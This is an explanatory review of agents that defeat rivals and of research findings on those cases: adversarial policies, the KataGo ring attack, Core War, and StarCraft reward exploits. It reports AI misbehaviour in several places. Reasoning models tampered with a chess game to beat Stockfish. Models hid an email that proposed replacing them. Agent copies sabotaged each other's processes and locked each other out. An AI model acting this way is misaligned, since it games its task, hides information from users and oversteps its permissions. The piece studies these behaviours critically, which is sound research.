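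Both behaviours carried over to real drones weighing 32 grams each. In one race, the drone slightly ahead swung wide as it entered a gate, forcing its opponent to the outside and into the gate's frame. In another flight, with its opponent already down, the drone took a visibly safer path. These are single examples, and Pasumarti and colleagues don't report how often real drones blocked each other or whether blocking won them more races. The drones also relied on a motion-capture system in the room to locate their opponents.

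Real races were less predictable than simulated ones. In simulation, the competitively trained policy won an average of 91% of its races against three other kinds of policy. In the real trials, each pair of policies met only three times on each track. On the simpler track, the competitive policy drew all three races against a policy trained with rewards for both progress and overtaking, because both drones crashed. That opponent flew erratically outside the simulator and consistently lost to the other policies, but its unfamiliar flying made the competitive policy crash every time, twice while clearly ahead.

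## Making a trained opponent malfunction

In the real drone races, an opponent that flew erratically made the strongest policy crash three times out of three, although nobody had trained the opponent to cause crashes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) deliberately looked for this kind of behaviour in *Adversarial Policies*. They trained new agents to beat the runners, kickers and wrestlers from Bansal and colleagues' simulated games. Some learned to make an opponent fall over without touching it.

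### Freezing the opponent

Gleave and colleagues call the frozen opponent the victim. They consider freezing it realistic because engineers who build safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults.

What happens next in a two-player game depends on the current state s, the attacker's action a and the victim's action b. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the next state is s′. A frozen victim picks each action b with a fixed probability π(b | s), so the attacker can treat the victim's choice as one more source of chance in the environment:

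T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum is over all the actions the victim might take. Averaging the attacker's reward in the same way leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, in which the attacker has to find the actions with the highest return in an environment with rules T′.

Suppose a runner stumbles and loses 70% of the time when the attacker, a blocker, lies down in a certain pose. The attacker can learn by trial and error that this pose wins 70% of games, without access to the runner's network and without knowing why it stumbles. If the runner were learning too, its policy π would keep changing, and so would the transition probabilities T′ that the attacker faces.

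### Winning from the ground

Gleave and colleagues tested the attack on You Shall Not Pass, Kick and Defend, and two versions of Sumo, one with humanoids and one with ants. The attacker received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1,360 million steps the victims had trained for. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

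In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over. In the best of five training runs, the attacker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the regular blocker that had trained alongside the runner.

The attacker also stayed on the ground in Kick and Defend, where it did better than the regular opponents against a typical victim. In Sumo a wrestler loses if it falls, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attackers won only 62% and 45% of games, doing worse than regular wrestlers.

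Attackers did poorly in Sumo with ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to confuse when the attacker controls more of what the victim observes. A humanoid's joint positions make up 24 of the numbers its opponent receives, while an ant's make up 15. But an ant also has four legs and is harder to topple, so a confused ant may stay up. Because ants and humanoids differ in both ways, comparing them can't show which difference explains the result.

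### The victim that couldn't see

The attacker might have been winning by getting in the way. To check, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the victim by replacing that part of the observation with constant values typical of the start of a game.

| Blocker in You Shall Not Pass | Result against the normal runner | Result against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular blocker | Blocker wins 47% | Blocker wins 78% |
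| Attacker on the ground | Blocker wins 86% | Runner wins 99% |

The runner did worse when it couldn't see a regular blocker, as expected, but it won almost every game when it couldn't see the attacker. Hiding the attacker from the runner wouldn't have stopped it from physically blocking the runner's path, so the attacker must have been winning through its effect on what the runner observed.

Strangeness alone doesn't seem to explain why the runner fell over. Opponents that moved at random or went limp were also strange to it, yet they won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. A limp body ends up on the ground too, so lying down isn't enough. The attacker had to find movements or poses that disrupted this particular runner. The evidence is weaker in Kick and Defend, where random and limp opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games.

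Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks. The attackers caused activity very different from what a regular opponent caused, and it varied more from one moment to the next.

Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the regular blocker. A runner that trained against both kept more of its skill, though the regular blocker now beat it 57% of the time instead of 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had. They still lay on the ground, but won by tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues find this somewhat promising because the retrained runners were apparently harder to confuse and the attackers had to return to physical contact.

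### Why self-play misses such weaknesses

The victims practised against old versions of their opponents, which all came from the same training process and were learning to block, kick or wrestle in the usual way. This practice was meant to prepare the victims for a range of strategies, but even the early versions, which often fell over, had not learned to fall in a way that confused a runner.

The original scoring may also have kept the trick out of training. Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker no reward for stopping the runner if the blocker ended up on the ground. They scored a Sumo match as a draw, which was no better than a loss, if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted both results as wins for the attacker. The victims' training partners therefore had less incentive than the attackers to learn to win from the ground or without contact.

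Gleave and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Two agents that train together can reach a point where neither gains from a small change to its policy, even though a very different policy would beat one of them easily. A new attacker starts from a random policy, so it may find a strategy that neither original agent would have reached.

An agent can also keep beating its latest opponent without getting any better. Suppose an agent starts out always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each new version learns to beat the one before. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again, so three rounds of learning have produced no improvement. No opponent can exploit a player that picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, but training against the newest version never produces such a player.

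Practising against all past versions of the opponent slows the cycle down. If the pool holds one version that plays rock and one that plays paper, the best reply is still paper. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, paper averages 0.5 points per game against this pool and scissors averages 0. Scissors becomes the better choice only when paper makes up more than two-thirds of the pool. If this process continues, the pool approaches a third of each move. All three moves soon enter the pool in rock-paper-scissors, but a humanoid can lie on the ground in countless ways, and its opponent may never practise against the one that makes it malfunction.

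### A collapse hidden by an even record

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes a training run in which two agents' results against each other didn't show that one of them was getting worse. The agents move around a 10 × 10 grid, claim each tile they step on, and can lock a tile so the other can't take it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. Singh calls this self-play, although the two agents learn independently.

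After 8,000 training games, the agent Singh tested won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000, it won only 21.6%. Its record against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout because the two were adapting to each other at about the same rate, so anyone who followed only those games would have thought training was going well.

Singh then replaced the partner with a random opponent in 20% of training games. Over ten new runs, agents trained for 12,000 games won an average of 77.1% of their test games, with individual results from 55.7% to 93.9%. This is weaker evidence of general skill than it looks, because the agents had practised against the same kind of opponent Singh used to test them.

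The original collapse comes from a single run of one small game. Another run suggests that random opponents aren't always enough. In that run, Singh included random opponents but left out a step that puts the network's inputs on a common scale. The agent's recent win rate in training rose to 97–100%, but it later won only 12.6% of its games against a random opponent.

Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, address a similar problem, in which an agent that learns to beat a new opponent after training can become easier for others to exploit. Their method has the agent practise against a model of the new opponent that stays close to a varied group of earlier opponents. They tested it on simulated bodies whose joints two agents shared, with one trying to move the body forward and the other backward. The agent learned to deal with the new opponent while remaining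 hard for a second, still-learning opponent to exploit.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The simulated humanoids were clumsy compared with human athletes, so better players might not have had such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo learned through self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

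Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an attacker against it, starting with weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones. The attacker couldn't see the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's replies.

Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and the attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The attacker then passed as well, which ended the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained with. Wang and colleagues stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the same attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

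Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the repaired program, with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues judge it to be much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

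KataGo's failure is narrower than the runner's. It goes on making legal moves, but it badly misjudges one kind of position.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players, amateurs lose to KataGo, and KataGo loses to the attacker, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. Wang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work arguing that such cycles become rarer among highly skilled players of games like Go. Mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training produced a superhuman player but did not reach such a strategy.

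A person can use the ring attack too. A Go expert among the researchers studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the method against several other Go programs, so the weakness isn't tied to KataGo or to one memorised sequence of moves.

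### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker was almost useless against it, winning none of 50 games at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

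*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table shows how attackers trained against each version performed.

| Version of the program | Attacker's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence against rings | 97.3% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
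| The same defence, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers trained in different ways and for different lengths of time. The win rates also depend on the amount of search. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536.

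In the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker until its play stopped improving. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo and started the next round. The final KataGo could beat all eight earlier attackers, but the ninth won 42% of its games against it after using about a quarter as much computing as the defender. A new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions used less than 5% as much computing as the defender and won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made KataGo considerably harder to attack when it searched more. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could train against.

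The remaining defence was a different network design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. An attacker still beat it in 78% of games. Even the original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

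Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, because an agent that faces only an opponent with its own strengths and weaknesses has little incentive to explore further. They inferred this by ruling out one alternative, and did not compare KataGo with an equally strong program trained differently. They also acknowledge that deep learning in general might cause the weakness, or that a much deeper transformer might not have it.

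Most of the successful attacks were variations on capturing a ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer says this is true of both the attack on the transformer and the one that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence. Human players find the differences slight and no variation much harder to handle than another, but a program that had learned to defend against one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues found one clear exception, which they call the gift attack. The attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stops it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

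Attack-and-defence training has had more encouraging results with language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and the defender improved fairly steadily on tests that were not part of its training. The Go defenders faced a harder test, though, because each played a new attacker trained specifically to beat it.

### Monsters that never fired

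An agent can also exploit a network that simulates the whole game, opponents included. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The agent's score is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a network to predict what would happen next, and then trained an agent entirely inside this learned copy of the game.

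In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games and made fireballs vanish as they formed in others. These tricks don't work in Doom itself. The monsters in the copy existed only as the network's predictions, and the agent's movements led to situations not covered by the recorded games, where those predictions were wrong. The agent also received the network's internal state as part of its input, which made the errors easier to exploit. Like a frozen victim, the network stayed the same while the agent searched for its mistakes.

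Ha and Schmidhuber made the copy of the game harder to exploit by adding randomness to its predictions. At the best setting, the agent survived for an average of 918 steps in the copy and 1,092 in the real game, compared with 210 for random play. With very little randomness, it survived for 2,086 steps in the copy but only 193 in the real game. At that setting, the monsters in the copy failed to fire whatever the agent did, so clever movement doesn't explain the high score there.

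## Stopping the program that plays the other side

KataGo kept playing when it was losing to the ring attack. A program can also lose because it stops running, which lets its opponent win without playing well. The best-known example comes from a student competition.

### Five in a row on an endless board

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the final project in a graduate class on artificial intelligence that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. Students wrote programs to play a version of tic-tac-toe that requires five in a row on a board with no edges. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry used a neural network produced by artificial evolution, a method that researchers had already applied to the board game Othello.

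The network received the state of the board and gave the coordinates of its next move. Its output units used an exponential function, so it could name squares an enormous distance from the rest of the game. The network evolved to do this straight away because doing so won a lot of games. The opposing programs kept the board in memory and enlarged it to include any square that a player named. When they tried to include the distant square, they ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

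One move could be enough to stop a program that stores every square of the board. If the board extends d squares in each direction from the centre, the program has to store (2d + 1)² squares, or roughly 4d², so a move ten times further away requires about a hundred times as much memory. The table assumes one byte per square.

| Distance of the move | Squares to store | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
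| 10 | 441 | Under 1 kilobyte |
| 1,000 | About 4 million | 4 megabytes |
| 10,000 | About 400 million | 400 megabytes |
| 100,000 | About 40 billion | 40 gigabytes |

A computer with 64 megabytes of memory, plenty for a personal computer in 1997, would run out if a move were about 4,000 squares away. An exponential output reaches that distance quickly. If the unit computes eˣ, an x of 5 gives a distance of 148 squares and an x of 10 gives 22,026. Doubling x therefore enlarges the board from about 88,000 squares to nearly 2 billion. These numbers are illustrations, since Lehman and colleagues don't say how far away the moves were.

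Memory use would grow more slowly if the move were distant in only one direction. A board 20 squares high and a million squares wide would need only 20 megabytes. A program that stored just the occupied squares would need little extra memory for a distant move, because it stores one pair of coordinates per move and a distant pair takes up little more room than a near one.

The network didn't need any information about its opponents' memory, because evolution kept the networks that won, and a forfeit counted as a win. Networks with random weights and exponential outputs would sometimes choose distant squares by accident, so the trick could easily arise, much as agents in Gathering first hit a rival by firing at random. But it could spread only if the networks practised against programs that crashed, and Lehman and colleagues don't say which opponents the networks practised against.

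The story is an anecdote, published 21 years after the event. Lehman and colleagues invited researchers to send in surprising results from artificial evolution, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They describe the collection as fact-checked and first-hand, and Miikkulainen is one of the co-authors. But the account gives no win rate and no details of the programs that crashed, and the editors were looking for good stories. It is decent evidence that the trick worked in this competition, but it doesn't show how often evolution finds such tricks.

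Lehman and colleagues classify the story as "unintended debugging", along with exploits of physics engines, because evolution had exposed a fault in software. They put experiments in which the researcher chose the wrong measure of success in a separate category.

### Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, the goal is to crash the other players' programs. Players write short programs called warriors, which a simulator loads into the memory of an imaginary computer. The memory is a ring of cells, typically 8,000, each holding one instruction. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn.

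Most real computers stop one program from overwriting another. Core War does not, and its memory does not separate instructions from data, so a warrior can overwrite any cell, including those that hold its own code.

A warrior starts with one process, a marker that moves through memory and shows which instruction the warrior will run next. An instruction called DAT ends any process that runs it. Dividing by zero also ends a process. If Red writes a DAT into a cell that Blue is about to run, Blue's process ends. A warrior can start more processes, and it is out of the game only when all of them have ended. It still gets only one instruction per turn, so a warrior with 100 processes runs each a hundredth as often.

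Players have developed several strategies. A bomber scatters DATs around the memory, a scanner looks for the enemy before attacking, and a replicator copies itself to many places so that some copy survives. A bomber that takes three turns to place each DAT and puts one in every tenth cell covers the whole memory in 2,400 turns. By then it has damaged any warrior that occupies at least ten cells in a row. That warrior dies only if its last process reaches one of the DATs, so it may survive if it has copies elsewhere.

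When a warrior dies, only a program inside the simulation stops and the computer running the simulator is unaffected, whereas the programs that crashed in the tic-tac-toe contest were real programs rather than simulated ones.

### Warriors written by a language model

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to breed Core War programs, called warriors. The model wrote new warriors and modified existing ones, and the simulator scored the results. The model itself didn't learn, but the warriors improved because the researchers kept the best ones and had the model modify them again.

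Each run began with one warrior. In the first round, the system searched for a second warrior that could beat the first. In the next round, it searched for one that did well against both, and so on. Earlier winners were left unchanged. Bansal and colleagues also had their wrestlers practice against old versions, but here all the opponents are old versions.

Within each round, the researchers sorted warriors into a grid by how many processes they started and how much memory they used. A new warrior competed only for the place that matched its behaviour, so an unusual program could survive long enough to lead to a better one. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single place, the search produced significantly weaker warriors.

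The scoring rule rewarded both surviving and killing opponents. In a battle between N warriors, the simulator spreads N points evenly over the length of the battle, and at every step the warriors still running share that step's points equally. Kumar and colleagues limited battles to 80,000 steps. If two warriors both survive a battle of that length, each scores 1. If one crashes the other at step 20,000, it gets half the points for the first quarter of the battle and all of them after that, for a total of 1.75, while its opponent gets 0.25. If it crashes its opponent at step 60,000 instead, it scores only 1.25.

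This reward is relative. With two warriors, it works much like Sims's formula for creatures competing for a cube, in which the two scores also add up to 2. In larger battles, all the survivors benefit from a kill. If one of ten warriors crashes at the start, each of the other nine can score 1.11 instead of 1, no matter which of them caused the crash.

The researchers first ran single rounds, each targeting one of 294 human-written warriors. The table shows how many of these warriors the resulting programs could handle.

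| Programs | Result against 294 human-written warriors |
|---|---|
| One warrior straight from the language model | Beats 1.7% on average |
| Best of eight such attempts, counted together | Beat 22.1% |
| Evolved specialists, counted together | Beat 89.1%; beat or tie with 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist | Beats or ties with 27.9% on average |

The 96.3% figure makes the specialists look stronger than they were, because it counts a human-written warrior as matched if any one of them could at least tie with it. A typical specialist had learned to beat the program it trained against but lost to most of the others.

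Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human-written warriors. They report 1,920 grids from these runs, which works out to 20 rounds per run. They then tested the winners one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors. The average share that a winner beat or tied with rose as the rounds went on. One warrior they chose as an example beat 80% of the human-written programs and tied with another 4%.

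When each new warrior had to face ten earlier winners instead of one, there were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, which fits the example in the previous section.

Winners from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which Kumar and colleagues had not expected. They measured a warrior's behaviour by its scores against each of the 317 human-written opponents. The code remained as varied as before, so the runs were finding different ways to write programs with similar results. The researchers compare this to insects and mammals evolving eyes independently.

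The convergence is weak. It shows up only in statistics over many runs, and it slows down so much that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Two warriors can also have similar scores without using similar tactics, since a bomber and a replicator may happen to beat the same opponents. The grids provide some evidence about tactics, as warriors that started many processes tended to score best. This makes sense because an opponent has to stop every one of those processes. The comparison is rough, however, because the researchers averaged scores that warriors had earned against different opponents.

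Some programs also caused trouble outside the game. Kumar and colleagues had to add safeguards to the simulator because language models exploited its edge cases, for example with numbers that grew enormous. A program that started with 2 and squared it 30 times would produce a number with about a billion binary digits, which takes up 134 megabytes. The distant square in tic-tac-toe caused a similar problem, since in both cases a few legal moves could demand more memory than the computer running the game had. Kumar and colleagues don't say whether any warrior won a battle this way.

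### Reasoning models against a chess engine

In early 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research had language models play chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and told the models to win. Sometimes a model tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay Stockfish.

OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in about 10%, according to Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing*. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried it only after the researchers nudged them with further prompts. o1-preview and R1 are reasoning models, which their developers trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. The researchers ran hundreds of games with each model, so the gap between o1-preview and R1 is too large to be due to chance.

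Most attempts failed. López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that only OpenAI's model won by breaking the rules, in 6% of games. If this percentage and the percentage of games with attempts refer to the same set of games, about one attempt in six succeeded.

Not all of this cheating was aimed at the opponent. Fortune (2025) reports that some models consulted a chess engine about what to play, which leaves the opponent in the game. But o1-preview once tampered with the game in a way that made the opposing engine resign. The 37% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often o1-preview tried to defeat that engine by means other than better moves.

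There are several objections to the setup. Palisade gave the models more access to the computer than a chess player needs, so they could tamper with the game in ways an ordinary chess website wouldn't allow. The engine was also far too strong for them, so a model told to win had no honest way to do it. And the task didn't clearly rule out cheating, at least as o1-preview interpreted it. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "chess"* quotes the model's written reasoning in one losing game, where it concluded that the task was to beat the engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

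A person given the same instruction would probably assume that the rules of chess applied, so although the wording may explain how a model came to cheat, it doesn't mean the researchers had asked it to. The wording also makes the cheating rates hard to apply elsewhere, because the models might have cheated much less if they had been told to follow the rules.

The rates also depend on both willingness and ability to cheat. *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on Chess.com, notes that some models couldn't figure out how to cheat. A model that never tampered with the game may have been less willing to cheat than o1-preview or just less capable. The article also points out that the study doesn't specify which version of Stockfish the models faced.

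Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, object that the study covers only a single toy setting. They built eight other settings, five of which involve no coding, and found that every leading model they tested exploited the task in most of them. They also compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning. The rate of exploits was between 32% and 170% higher after this training. (These are relative increases, so a 50% increase would take a rate of 20% to 30%.)

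In one of the pairs, DeepSeek R1, which was also in the chess study, exploited the tasks 56% more often than DeepSeek V3, the model its developers trained it from. This makes it more plausible that reasoning training had something to do with the cheating at chess. But differences in ability complicate this comparison too, because the models without reasoning training struggled more in the harder settings and so had fewer chances to exploit them.

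Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested two changes that address the objections to the chess study. They gave models an explicit way to give up on a task, and told them not to exploit particular features of it. Both changes substantially reduced exploits but didn't eliminate them. A model that can resign, or that is clearly told to play by the rules, should therefore cheat less at chess too, but it might not stop entirely.

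One of the eight settings involves a rival of sorts. The model decides which of a user's emails the user should read. In one email, a colleague recommends replacing this email assistant with a better one. In a second version of the test, the colleague instead recommends replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat service. The researchers count it as an exploit if the model hides the first message more often than the second. A model that hid the first in 30% of trials and the second in 10% would have an exploit rate of 20%. Hiding the message does nothing to the rival program itself, but it can keep the user from hearing about it.

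### Three agents on one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a conflict between agents assigned ordinary programming work. Anthropic started three copies of the same model and asked each to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours.

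As in Masumori and Ikegami's survival tests, the agents here were language models that acted on their earlier training and their instructions, and they received no reward during the experiment. The experiment was neither a scored game nor self-play.

The agents had a familiar incentive to remove their rivals, however. Each agent had instructions only to finish a program in one language, and the other two kept undoing its work. All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another by stopping each other's processes, and they took steps to protect their own work.

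Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted them into four groups by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The fourth group contained the episodes that never settled.

| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
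| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, so a truce in fewer than half |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of the 120 episodes, failing only two or three times. But this figure measures only how the conflicts ended, and a truce could come after considerable damage. Models in the Mythos class often locked the other agents out before undoing this and making peace. An agent that is better at working with computers can also use force faster, and Anthropic found no simple relation between a model's general ability and its willingness to cooperate.

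The agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then apologised in writing, cleaned up what they had done and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly". Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating.

In several episodes, the three copies of Mythos 5 instead agreed to hold a contest between the three programming languages and keep whichever version of the software performed best. They still competed over the terms. An agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". When Rust won, the other two accepted the result and abandoned what their own users had asked for. Whether that is good behaviour depends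 on whether one would rather an agent follow its instructions or drop them to end a conflict.

Anthropic tested only its own models, in one scenario, and gave them instructions that they couldn't all carry out. It says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test, but the results don't show how often such conflicts happen there. Using three copies of one model may also have affected the results, since Anthropic found in other experiments that copies tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where they could talk to each other, for instance, they all defected at once and lowered everyone's reward. Agents from different developers might escalate less evenly, or misunderstand each other more.

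The same article describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same goods, with instructions to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and they matched each other's prices even without one. Sellers can all profit from high prices at the same time, so none of them needed to drive the others out. The three programmers could not all succeed in this way, because at most one of them could finish the job as instructed.

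## What the cases show about specifying a reward

Anthropic's three programming agents came into conflict because people had given them instructions that they couldn't all carry out. But in most of the classic cases where an agent removed a rival, nobody had written the wrong reward.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

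Under this definition, whether a behaviour counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer wanted. Leibo and colleagues say their aim in Gathering was descriptive. They asked what social effects emerge when agents use a particular learning rule, and had no view on what each agent should do, so the agents that shot each other didn't depart from any intended behaviour. But if a farmer gave two harvesting robots the same reward and the same beam, the same behaviour would be specification gaming, because the farmer would want the largest total harvest and robots that keep shooting each other pick less.

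### Flawed scores and leaky environments

Dharna and colleagues divide these failures into two overlapping groups. In the first, the score is flawed, so an agent can score highly with legitimate moves that miss the point of the task. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but a bug or gap in the environment lets the agent avoid the challenge. Designers usually fix a flawed score by changing what earns reward, and a faulty environment by repairing the bug or adding a rule. Krakovna and colleagues count both as specification errors because they treat choosing the training environment as part of specifying the task.

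The table applies these questions to the main cases.

| Case | What earned reward | What made removal possible | Did the designers expect it? | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Picking apples | A beam that suspends a rival | Yes, they set out to test for it | Nothing |
| Commons game | Picking apples | A similar beam | They supplied the beam | Took the beam away for comparison |
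| Sims's creatures | Being closer to the cube than the opponent | Solid bodies | Sims wanted creatures to keep opponents away, but left the method open | Made tall creatures start further back |
| Run to Goal | Reaching the goal first | Bodies that can collide | Not stated | No change reported |
| Hide-and-seek | Hiding, or finding the hiders | Movable boxes and ramps | Boxing in the seekers was a complete surprise | Added outer walls and a penalty for leaving, after hiders ran away |
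| Collapsing humanoids | Winning | A frozen opponent with a weakness | Yes, they were looking for it | Retrained the opponent |
| Five in a row | Winning | Opponents that ran out of memory | No | No change reported |
| Core War | Outlasting the opponent | Memory that any program can overwrite | Yes, it is the aim of the game | Added safeguards to the simulator |

The table leaves out the chess and programming experiments with language models, because those models weren't earning a reward.

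In Gathering and the commons game, the designers built in a means of conflict so that they could study it. In Core War, crashing the other program is the stated aim, so a program that does it has played well. The five-in-a-row contest is different because rewarding wins was sensible, and the weakness was in the opposing programs.

The five-in-a-row trick also relied on the rule that a program forfeits if it crashes. A distant move would have gained nothing if the organisers had replayed games that ended in a crash, so one could also call the forfeit rule a flaw in the scoring. That would be harsh, because a contest needs some rule for crashes and a forfeit is the obvious choice.

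In hide-and-seek, hiders can lock the ramps, which the rules allow, or push a ramp through the wall, which exploits a fault in the simulator. Both leave the seekers without a ramp and earn the same reward.

### Enemies worth more alive

In all of these cases, agents removed rivals because it raised their score. A group of agents that were rewarded for hurting their enemies learned to keep those enemies alive.

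*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit in one army, and that army's agents all share a reward. The game's scripted AI, which doesn't learn, controls the enemy. The researchers wanted agents to win as many battles as possible, but a reward for winning alone is hard to learn from, so the default reward includes points for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning.

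Some units also have shields, which absorb damage and grow back if nobody hits the unit for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by sparing an enemy they could have killed, letting its shield recover and then shooting the shield down again.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one enemy remains and its shield is down. Killing it earns the agents 310 points: 100 for damage to its health, 10 for the kill and 200 for winning. Each time they let the shield grow back and destroy it again, they earn another 50. If they do this four times before killing the enemy, they earn 510. If they do it seven times and run out of time, the game counts the battle as a defeat, but they still earn 350, which is more than they would have earned by killing the enemy at once.

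*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same behaviour with a different learning algorithm. Three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, fought five Zealots, which have to get close to attack. The Stalkers soon learned to win almost every battle by shooting and then retreating. Later in training, their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable, apparently because they were keeping Zealots alive to damage them again. This result suggests that at least one later version of the reward still allowed the shield exploit, although Dharna and colleagues say that the designers patched it.

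The agents learned to fight before they learned to exploit the reward, so a researcher who had stopped training early would have seen nothing wrong. This fits a warning from Krakovna and colleagues that a slight error in a specification may do no harm until an algorithm is good enough to find the intricate solution the error allows.

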